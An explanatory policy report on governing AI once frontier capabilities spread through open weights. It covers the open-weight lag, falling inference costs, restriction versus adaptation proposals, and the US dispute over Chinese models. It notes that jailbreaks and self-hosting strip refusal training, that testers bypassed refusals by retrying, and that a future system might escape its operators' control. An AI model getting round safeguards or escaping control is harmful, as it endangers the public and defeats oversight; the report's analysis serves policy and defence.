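# Governing advanced AI once it is widely available, and reaching agreement that the risk is real

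## How fast AI capabilities spread and what a plan must do

AI governance is the set of laws, agreements, company policies and technical controls through which people try to steer how artificial intelligence develops and who uses it. Most of it relies on the fact that only a few companies can build the most capable systems, so governments have few parties to regulate. Governance becomes harder once almost anyone can afford to run systems with capabilities that only those companies used to have. Many people who think advanced AI is dangerous cannot say what should happen then, and many others doubt that it is dangerous.

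A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Like nearly all current AI systems, it is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, a computer works through a huge body of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve the outputs. Training and running a model both take compute, the processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips, but producing an answer takes much less of it than training. Training produces a file containing the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps this file on its own servers and sells access to the model, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download, run and modify.

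Misuse is harm that people do with AI on purpose, for instance by hacking a power grid or making a pathogen. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against their operators' intentions and that nobody can reliably stop. Wide availability most clearly increases the risk of misuse, because each new user might intend harm. Loss of control depends mainly on how capable a system is and how its developer trained it, although wide availability also adds operators who may run a system carelessly.

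### Routes by which a capability spreads

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the hardware to run them gets the model's full capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes the control the developer gives up. Every request to a closed model passes through the company's servers, so the company can watch for dangerous requests, ban a customer, repair a safeguard after somebody finds a way around it, or withdraw the model. Published weights run on the user's own computer, which need not connect to the developer, so the developer can't monitor requests or close accounts. Nobody can recall released weights, because people who already have the file can copy it and pass it on even after the download page is taken down.

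The safeguard that remains in a downloaded model is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, but a user who holds the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI's testers got past occasional refusals of their hacking tasks by DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, just by trying again a few times. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, may be more robust than other Chinese open-weight models against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). But it added that people who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however robust they are.

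AISI notes that publishing a model's weights lets organisations keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a special task, and rely on a version that no provider can change or discontinue. Some safety research is also impossible without the weights. Anyone considering a policy that would end publication has to count the loss of these benefits.

An intruder or disloyal employee who steals a closed model's weights gets its full capability at once, without paying to train it. But a government that steals a model would probably keep it to itself, so theft may add one capable actor without making the capability generally available.

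A developer can imitate a stronger model without breaking into its owner's servers to steal the weights. The developer sends the model a large number of prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones, a technique called distillation. The developer still needs chips and skilled staff, but can skip some of the costly work of discovering how to get good answers.

Training a model to a given level of capability also takes less computation over time. The research group Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. It estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the GPT-4 of March 2023, which scores 126 on the index, and that DeepSeek used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ to train the open-weight V3.2 of December 2025, which scores 146. In under three years, it became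 possible to build a much better model with a fifth of the computation, although some of that saving may come from imitation rather than better methods. Running a model of a given capability also takes less hardware over time. According to Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*, models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year or less.

AI capabilities usually spread through paid access. Anyone with an account can use a closed model within limits set by the company, which can tighten those limits or cut the user off. This is the only route that a developer can reverse. Even so, some users find jailbreaks, and customers can save the model's answers and use them to train another model.

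### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Researchers measure it by taking the best open-weight model's score on a test and finding when a closed model first scored as well. The result depends a good deal on the test and on the date used as the end of the lag.

Epoch AI averages the gap on its capabilities index over a period of months, and has a separate index for hacking and related cyber skills. AISI's July study tested models on 70 short cyber tasks and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must complete an attack from start to finish. Some of the short tasks were within reach of a technically minded novice and others required ten years' experience, and models had five attempts at each. One range, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step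 attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. CAISI ran its own evaluations of GLM-5.2 the same month.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used a public index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to measure how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Another 2026 analysis covered 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with questions that are at least partly private. For each threshold score, usually every five percentage points, the analysts recorded how many months passed between the first closed model reaching it and the first open model doing so.

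| Measurement | Date | Open-weight models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall index | October 2025 | Average of the leaders | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, overall index | May 2026 | Average of the leaders since January | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, overall | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
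| CAISI, cyber | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, overall index | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | Leaders on each | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | Leaders on each | 8–10 months |

The estimates differ partly because they test different skills. Epoch AI's two results suggest that open-weight models are weaker at hacking than at other things, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cyber. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months comes from a single model that did better on short tasks than on long ones. AISI treats the 7-month figure as weaker evidence because it had fewer cyber ranges than short tasks, and because it could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked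 hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

Another likely cause of the difference between public and private benchmarks is that public questions can end up in a model's training data, by accident or because a developer wants a good score. The model then does better on the test than on unfamiliar work of the same kind. Private questions limit this. If this explains the difference, the 8-to-10-month gap is closer to the truth, and the gap in everyday work may be wider still. But private tests can also overstate the gap. Their owners often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a poorly configured host can lower a model's score without anyone noticing.

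The measured lag between open-weight and closed models depends on the date of counting. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, published the model's weights on 4 November 2026, when it matched a closed model that was 64 days old. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so Raschka's count had grown to 93 days. A release-day figure measures the lag when it is shortest, while an average over several months also includes the time between releases. The release-day lag also varies widely between models. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 130 days and Amazon's Ergo 175.

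The measurements also disagree on the trend. AISI had earlier found a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks for models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap narrowed. Epoch AI's overall figure rose from three months to four over roughly the same period. On the 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. The safest reading is that the lag has stayed between two and ten months, with no trend clear enough to plan on.

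These figures all give the age of the level that open-weight models have just reached, and today's frontier may spread faster or more slowly. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in hacking ability. In July, AISI could not tell whether open-weight developers would repeat the jump as quickly as they had matched earlier advances. By December, it had much of the answer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on three new ranges with stronger security measures, the open-weight model matched one that had represented the closed frontier in June. Neither model completed the hardest range. AISI judged that the lag had broadly held, so the models anyone can download had become considerably more dangerous after about the usual delay.

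Unreleased models also make the lag harder to measure. The count starts when a closed model becomes publicly available, but the company has the model before then, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose a company's internal model reaches some level in January, the company starts selling it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The published lag is four months, but the real lag is seven. The extra three months help the public prepare only if the company warns people or lets defenders use the model early. Open-weight developers hold models back too. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but published the weights only in November, so a count that ends when the weights are published overstates how long a rival company needs to catch up.

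### The falling cost of a fixed capability

The lag is the time until a capability is free to download. The cost of using the capability is changing much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise an Epoch AI study that tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, a new OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. Across the benchmarks, the cost of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

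If the trend continues, the cost of a given task will fall by a factor of 13 each year, so a task that costs $1,000 now would cost about $77 in a year and about $6 in two. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which the developers had published but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal group can afford a few attacks at that price, but at $6 the cost of the model would hardly limit anyone.

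The 13-fold fall in price is an average, and the rate changes over time. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level of capability falls by about 75-fold a year at first, slowing to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. The fastest fall therefore comes while a government would still be working out what the capability is. One explanation they offer is that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. The rate also varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles to 16- to 19-fold in mathematics.

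Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall in price at 5- to 10-fold, and it cites earlier work that found falls from about 3-fold on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Even at 5-fold, the $1,000 task costs $40 after two years. Depending on the estimate used, a capability becomes trivially cheap a year or two sooner or later.

For hacking, AISI's prices are more direct evidence than exam questions. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later, cost $0.28. The saving was smaller between Claude Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12. These are advertised prices, and a company may be selling at a loss to win customers. Roodman and Bye also warn against reading their numbers as exact. A real attack includes much that a benchmark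 leaves out, such as failed attempts and checking the results. A biological weapon also requires laboratory work, which cheaper computation doesn't make any cheaper.

All of these are costs of running a model, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out about the Epoch AI study, so the 13-fold figure does not apply to training. Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model pays only to run it, because the developer has already paid for the training. The cost of training limits how many companies and governments could build such a model from scratch and publish it.

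### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes policies with frontier targets from policies with fixed-capability targets, which can sound alike but have opposite prospects. A frontier policy aims to control or monitor only the most advanced systems at any given time. A fixed-capability policy aims to control one level of ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, however cheap that level becomes to reach.

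Each year's best AI model takes more compute to build than the previous year's, so few groups can build it, and their data centres are hard to hide. Toner notes that a frontier training cluster may hold hundreds of thousands of leading chips. Compute is also concentrated in a few countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A rule that covers only frontier models therefore binds few parties, provided that someone keeps raising its compute threshold. New computing capacity doubles every nine months, so a threshold that nobody updates soon covers ordinary systems.

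The number of people who can reach any fixed level of AI capability grows over time. Toner compares this to a world in which advances in nuclear technology kept reducing the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. Inspectors could start with large stockpiles and enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone who owned a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The system would grow more intrusive and less effective every year. Toner says AI is developing this way, although nuclear technology did not, and that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

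Whether a measure is sensible or hopeless therefore depends on its target. Export controls on chips may limit how many actors can train a frontier model, but they cannot stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement. But the misuse people fear most, biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, calls for a fixed-capability target. In cyber security, some officials may already regard that target as lost. In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint warning about AI. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took it to mean that the agencies no longer think powerful hacking capabilities can be kept in well-meaning hands.

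One objection is that the most advanced models determine the outcome even for misuse, because a defender with this year's model can beat an attacker with last year's. Toner accepts that this will work to some extent in some cases, but sees it as one part of a wider effort to use the adaptation buffer. This buffer is the period between when a dangerous capability is foreseen and when it becomes widely available.

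Toner leaves loss of control out of the argument because people have long experience of powerful tools in bad hands but none of machines more capable than themselves. Loss of control belongs under frontier targets only at the start, when the first system able to escape its operators' control will presumably be among the most advanced of its day. If some fixed level of ability is enough for a system to escape control, that level will become cheaper to reach, and in time a small company or a careless individual could reach it. Controls on the frontier would then have delayed the danger, and their value would depend on whether researchers had used the delay to find a way to make systems at that level safe.

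### Five questions for any plan

People on every side of the argument confuse whether a risk is real with whether anyone has a workable response to it. A file can be dangerous even if nobody can recall it. Toner criticizes opponents of nonproliferation, the policy of preventing a dangerous capability from reaching more actors, because many of them argue that it would be draconian and would fail, then stop without addressing the underlying problem. Others make the opposite mistake and treat the size of a danger as proof that some proposal against it can work. Toner also suspects that some advocates of restriction cite terrorism because it sounds more respectable than their real fear, an AI takeover, and so end up defending permanent restrictions when they only want a delay of a year or two.

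Confusion of this kind is costly for governments that face the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting before the evidence is firm and waiting until it may be too late. They need to know what a proposal would do if the risk were real, and they can find that out before they settle how likely the risk is. Five questions bring out most of it:

1. What does the plan control? It may be the weights, the chips, access to a service, or something outside AI altogether, such as the supply of laboratory materials. This is also where a frontier target parts from a fixed-capability target.
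2. By what means? A rule against dangerous models needs a test that identifies them, and a limit on training needs a way to detect training.
3. Who enforces it? A company can close an account and a state can fine a company, but no existing body has authority over every country that can train a strong model.
4. Why would the parties comply? Those with the most to gain from breaking the rule need a reason to keep it, whether that is a penalty, a benefit, or confidence that their rivals are keeping it too.
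5. How long does it hold as costs fall? A plan that works for 18 months may be well worth having if something else is ready at the end of them.

A national law could forbid companies to publish the weights of any model able to write working attacks on common software. It would target a fixed capability and act at the point of publication. Models would be tested before release, which AISI and CAISI already know how to do. A regulator would enforce the law, and companies would comply because they feared the fines. If the United States had passed this law at the start of December 2026, it would have bound Amazon, whose Ergo was then the best American open-weight model, but not Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months ahead by Raschka's count. Someone who could no longer get the American model would have downloaded a better Chinese one. The law fails on the fourth question, because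 the developer that matters most has no reason to obey it.

An agreement among all the countries that now produce strong open-weight models would fix that fault but raise the fifth question. The compute needed to train a banned model would keep falling, so each year more companies, and later universities and small groups, could build one. The agreement would have to cover all of them to keep the capability out of circulation. Every copy published before the agreement took effect would still work, and would become cheaper to run.

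## The case for restricting access to dangerous capabilities

People who favour restriction argue that one successful attack could kill a very large number of people, that somebody will attempt one, and that every month that most would-be attackers lack the means reduces the total risk. On this view, a ban on publishing dangerous models would be useful even though it would not stop every foreign developer.

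If one person in ten million would commit mass murder given an easy way to do it, a tool used by 100 million people reaches ten such people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as a group that attempted mass murder. Its members had limited expertise, yet they made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. A similar group with an AI system to guide it through designing and spreading a pathogen could do far more harm, because a pathogen, unlike sarin, multiplies after a small release.

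Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it favours attackers and the harm could become catastrophic. They would restrict capabilities for biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. A cure takes longer to develop than a new pathogen takes to spread, and a power or water company may leave a known software flaw unfixed for years because it cannot interrupt its service. A web browser that gets frequent updates is much easier to defend. The case for restriction therefore has to be made separately for each capability, and it is weaker where defenders can catch up.

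### Chips, weights and safeguards

The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states. Its three measures are tracking chips, securing model weights, and building safeguards into the models that companies sell.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and buyers would report every resale or move. Inspectors would check the chips in data centres against the declared inventory, helped by cameras that reveal tampering. The chips could also check their own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, enough to identify the country, by timing signals from several known landmarks. A chip would shut down if it had crossed a forbidden border or failed to renew its authorisation. Hendrycks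 and colleagues expect some smuggling to continue and aim only to reduce it.

Proponents of chip controls justify the focus on chips with a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its benchmark performance. This correlation is a good reason to watch anyone training a powerful model, but a weaker reason to expect chip controls to stop misuse, because someone who downloads a finished model needs only enough chips to run it.

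To secure model weights, companies would vet their staff, limit access to those who need it, and get help from intelligence agencies in spotting intruders. The paper sets a modest goal of keeping out well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. It argues that keeping out a superpower's spies would take years and drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of research staff at most American AI companies. It also considers theft by a rival superpower less dangerous than publication, which puts a model within reach of terrorists. It therefore proposes an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

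Companies use several layers of safeguards. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when its internal activity relates to weapons. They also check customers' identities, so that a virologist with a legitimate need can get answers that an anonymous account cannot. By early 2025, some systems had withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass their safeguards before one succeeded. One proposal is for governments to test the safeguards and make developers partly liable for serious misuse. Its proponents prefer this approach to licensing because best practice changes every year.

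All of these layers depend on the company running the model, so none of them works once the weights are published. The ban on publishing the weights of models with expert-level virology skills is therefore the most important part of the plan once open-weight models are close to the frontier, but the plan includes little on how to get every country with a capable developer to join the ban.

### Deterrence by sabotage

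The main idea of *Superintelligence Strategy* is a separate proposal about rival governments. A state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would frighten its rivals because it could use the system to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger them all. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rivals to wreck the project rather than wait, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side dared to strike first.

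A rival would start with spying. It could then secretly sabotage training, for instance by corrupting data or making chips fail more often. After that, it could move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants and, as a last resort, missiles. According to the paper, probably no state could protect itself. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a hacker or disloyal employee could still get at it. To keep the standoff from turning into a war, the paper recommends that each side make clear in advance what it would attack and how. It also recommends building data centres far from cities and holding inspections that help rivals tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service.

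A threat of sabotage works only if there is something to destroy and an owner who fears losing it. A frontier project has both, since its data centre is visible from space and a government or company has billions of dollars at stake. A model that thousands of people have downloaded has no central site, and bombing the developer's data centre would leave every copy intact. A terrorist group running one of those copies would be hard to find and might not care about threats. For this reason the paper treats terrorists separately and focuses on limiting what they can do instead of what they want to do. It also argues that deterrence fails if extremists acquire large stocks of chips. Sabotage could slow the spread of a capability by stopping anyone from building it, but it does not work against a capability already in circulation.

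### Graduated release of open-weight models

A complete ban on open weights would prevent a lot of useful research. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research organisation, propose that developers open each model only as far as they can show is safe.

Before a model is released, government institutes such as AISI would work with specialists in fields like chemical weapons and critical infrastructure to set danger thresholds and test what the model can do in specific threat scenarios. Security agencies could contribute classified knowledge without publishing it. The developer would then present a safety case, which consists of precise claims about why the model is safe, the evidence for them, and an argument connecting the two.

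Access depends on the results:

- Most models would remain free for anyone to download.
- If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as biomedical databases such as UK Biobank share data with approved users.
- Other researchers could use such a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that lets them experiment without obtaining the weights.
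- If no arrangement was safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

Once a model is released, Özcan and colleagues would rely on society to catch dangers that testing missed. National teams would track incidents such as AI-written attack code, run exercises and share warnings with other countries. Biosecurity agencies would tighten checks on laboratory equipment and materials. The researchers also want more work on safeguards that survive in published weights, such as training a model to resist tampering, or "unlearning", which removes dangerous knowledge from it. They describe these methods as early-stage.

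The restricted download is the riskiest option because a single leak makes the model permanently public. A sandbox avoids that danger but rules out research that needs the weights. The scheme is also voluntary. Özcan and colleagues report that Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But no common standard existed for measuring that risk, and nobody could have made DeepSeek apply one.

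### Gains from outside the model

Graduated release assumes that a test before publication can show how dangerous a model will be. In *Position*, a June 2026 paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues argue that this assumption is getting weaker. A model's abilities also depend on what people add to it after training.

More computation at the time of use can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and combine the results. With such a technique, a small open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek's V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. A model can also gain capabilities from a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, divides up its work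 and feeds results back to it. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. A government or company may also have secret data or special equipment that the model's developer could not use in testing.

These gains cost little compared with training a new model, and once somebody publishes the design of a scaffold, anyone can copy it. This can undermine rules aimed at the model. A model that passed its test may become dangerous a year later, when someone builds a better tool for it. An older open-weight model may also reach a level of capability that regulators thought only the latest closed models had. In autumn 2026, an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security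 Committee (2026), the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. A test of the DeepSeek model alone would not have covered that combination.

The most impressive scaffolds have used models at or near the frontier, which supports the objection that the underlying model still sets the limit. Goemans and colleagues accept that testing models remains useful, but reply that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level with additions of this kind. They also suggest regulating the companies that build powerful systems on top of models, and having cloud providers watch for suspicious use. The release threshold for an open-weight model should be well below the danger level, because the tools will improve and nobody can withdraw the weights.

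### The American dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In 2026, the US government showed that it could restrict a closed American model within days. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). By mid-July, officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest American models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although a White House official denied that the White House approved companies' releases.

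On 17 July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within hours it led a public ranking for web-interface programming, with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631. Axios reported that the release revived earlier efforts in Washington to shut out such models, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. The Commerce Department had drafted rules against Chinese open models in summer 2025, but officials who feared the rules would hurt innovation blocked them.

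*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists several options the administration had short of a ban, including limits on government purchasing, cybersecurity warnings and other regulatory pressure. The Commerce Department had also considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. This might not have stopped Americans from getting the laboratories' technology without a licence, because Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) is on the list and anyone can still download its models.

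Nvidia and 24 other companies objected immediately, publishing an open letter on 24 July against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. They warned that such restrictions would undermine competition and drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further and argued that American companies should remain free to use Chinese models. The signatories had commercial reasons to object. They included chipmakers, server vendors and cloud operators, and none of them sold access to a closed frontier model (James, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). OpenAI, which does sell such access, signed later.

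The White House was still considering a ban in late August, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026). In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that, by mid-October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation.

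In November the administration was discussing a much milder measure. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a plan to make American companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped embarrassment would discourage companies from using the models without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. By then the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese, and a US government website had used an Alibaba model.

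On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. The committees warned that anyone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model with a few thousand dollars of computation. Their recommendations cover building an American alternative, tracking which models companies run, sharing information on threats, punishing illicit distillation and working with allies.

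The dispute was an imperfect test of whether restriction prevents misuse, because much of the worry in Washington was about dependence on China and stolen technology, and most of the measures were aimed at law-abiding American companies. Rules for government contractors or on disclosing suppliers would not apply to a criminal who downloads Kimi K3, and even a fully enforced ban on corporate use would not have affected that person's access. Still, the dispute is discouraging for anyone who hopes for stronger controls. A government alarmed by these models spent four months on measures that would affect only lawful users, and in that time it adopted neither a ban nor a disclosure rule.

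### Who would have to comply

The five questions show where each proposal depends on somebody who has little reason to cooperate.

| Measure | What it controls | Means | Enforcer | Reason to comply | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Advanced AI chips | Licences, inspections, location checks | Export-control agencies | Fines, prosecution, loss of supply | While the capability needs many advanced chips |
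| Weight security | Closed models' files | Staff vetting, limited access | Developers, with government help | Protecting a valuable asset | Until an open-weight model catches up |
| Safeguards | Use of closed models | Refusals, filters, identity checks | Developers | Liability for misuse | Until an open-weight model catches up |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Frontier projects | Spying, cyberattacks, military threats | Rival states | Fear of losing the project | While such projects are large and visible |
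| Graduated release | Publication of weights | Tests, then limited access | Nobody at present | Reputation | Until a leak or a rival's release |
| Disclosure rule | Companies' use of Chinese models | Notices on websites | Undecided | Legal duty | Does not hold the capability back |

Companies are most likely to comply with requirements for weight security and safeguards because they already want to protect their models and avoid lawsuits. But these measures no longer keep a capability restricted once any developer publishes an equally capable model. Graduated release would solve this problem if all the leading open-weight developers took part, especially the Chinese developers, whose participation matters most.

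China might restrict publication for its own reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that self-preservation led Washington to work with Moscow and Beijing on weapons of mass destruction, and a Chinese city is as vulnerable to a terrorist's pathogen as an American one. China also has commercial and strategic motives. Some Chinese developers now require large business users to negotiate separate agreements, and the House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a limit would do more to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities than anything Washington discussed in 2026, though Beijing could lift it whenever exporting its models seemed more useful.

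### Tighter control or a few months' delay

The main objection to restriction, on the last of the five questions, is that keeping a fixed capability out of circulation takes more intrusive control every year, as Toner's comparison with uranium suggests. As long as the capability needs a large cluster of advanced chips, regulators can watch a few hundred buyers. Once it runs on a handful of rented chips, they have to watch the customers of cloud companies. Goemans and colleagues doubt that this is practical, because critics have found identity checks for cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules, and inspecting what customers do may be neither legal nor affordable at the necessary scale. When the capability fits on a gaming chip, the location checks and renewable authorisations proposed for data centres would have to be built into home computers, and older chips without those features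 would still work.

Supporters of restriction can reply that they only ever meant it to be temporary. Suppose that defenders need three years to finish a protection against some attack, that the means of attack will become freely available in one year, and that each year of exposure after that carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The two years before the protection is ready then carry a risk of about 4%. Holding the capability back for another six months reduces the risk to about 3%, a large gain if the catastrophe would kill millions. But the delay reduces the risk only if defenders are already working on the protection. If they start only once the capability is in circulation, they are exposed for the full three years, a risk of about 6%, and a six-month restriction postpones that exposure without shortening it.

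Anthropic delayed access in this way in April 2026, when it judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability and gave it to a small group of partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore kept that ability from the general public for about five months. Anthropic lost some sales, but nobody had to monitor home computers. A short restriction on a new closed model can be worth the lost sales if defenders use the time. Trying to restrict the same capability after September would have required far more surveillance and achieved much less.

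## The case for preparing society instead of restricting access

Project Glasswing gave defenders about five months. People who favour preparation want governments to focus mostly on using such periods well, because they expect dangerous capabilities to reach nearly everyone eventually. They want software companies, utilities, hospitals and laboratory suppliers to be ready when that happens. Many of them would accept a short restriction, but not as the main defence.

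### The adaptation buffer

Toner shares the fear of misuse that drives supporters of restriction, and agrees that society can't yet reliably prevent it. She disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues only about whether governments must therefore indefinitely prevent the spread of models that enable such misuse. She proposes that society instead make the most of the adaptation buffer, the period when it knows roughly what attackers will soon be able to do but most of them can't yet do it.

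The development and spread of automated hacking can be dated fairly clearly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that by May 2024 two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, had invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, the company's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call it the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). The time to prepare before such a model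 became widely available would therefore end around the end of August, more than two years after the agencies first invested.

By then, software companies needed to have narrowed the "patch gap", the time between publishing a security fix and getting it to users. GLM-5.3 exploited this gap in its $1,000 attacks on Firefox. Working out a flaw from its published fix used to take so much skill and time that few attackers could do it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours per attack, and its fastest attempt took 12. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed. Both browsers now ship updates weekly, which may be too slow against an attacker who needs two days. Companies can close part of the gap without AI by keeping a fix private until it is ready to ship.

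During the five months, Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But a published patch also shows attackers where to look, and users are exposed until they install it, so finding flaws faster helps less if patches are still slow to reach them.

Toner's suggestions for the buffer are not limited to using AI against AI. In cyber security, they include training infrastructure operators and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. In biology, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She offers these as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

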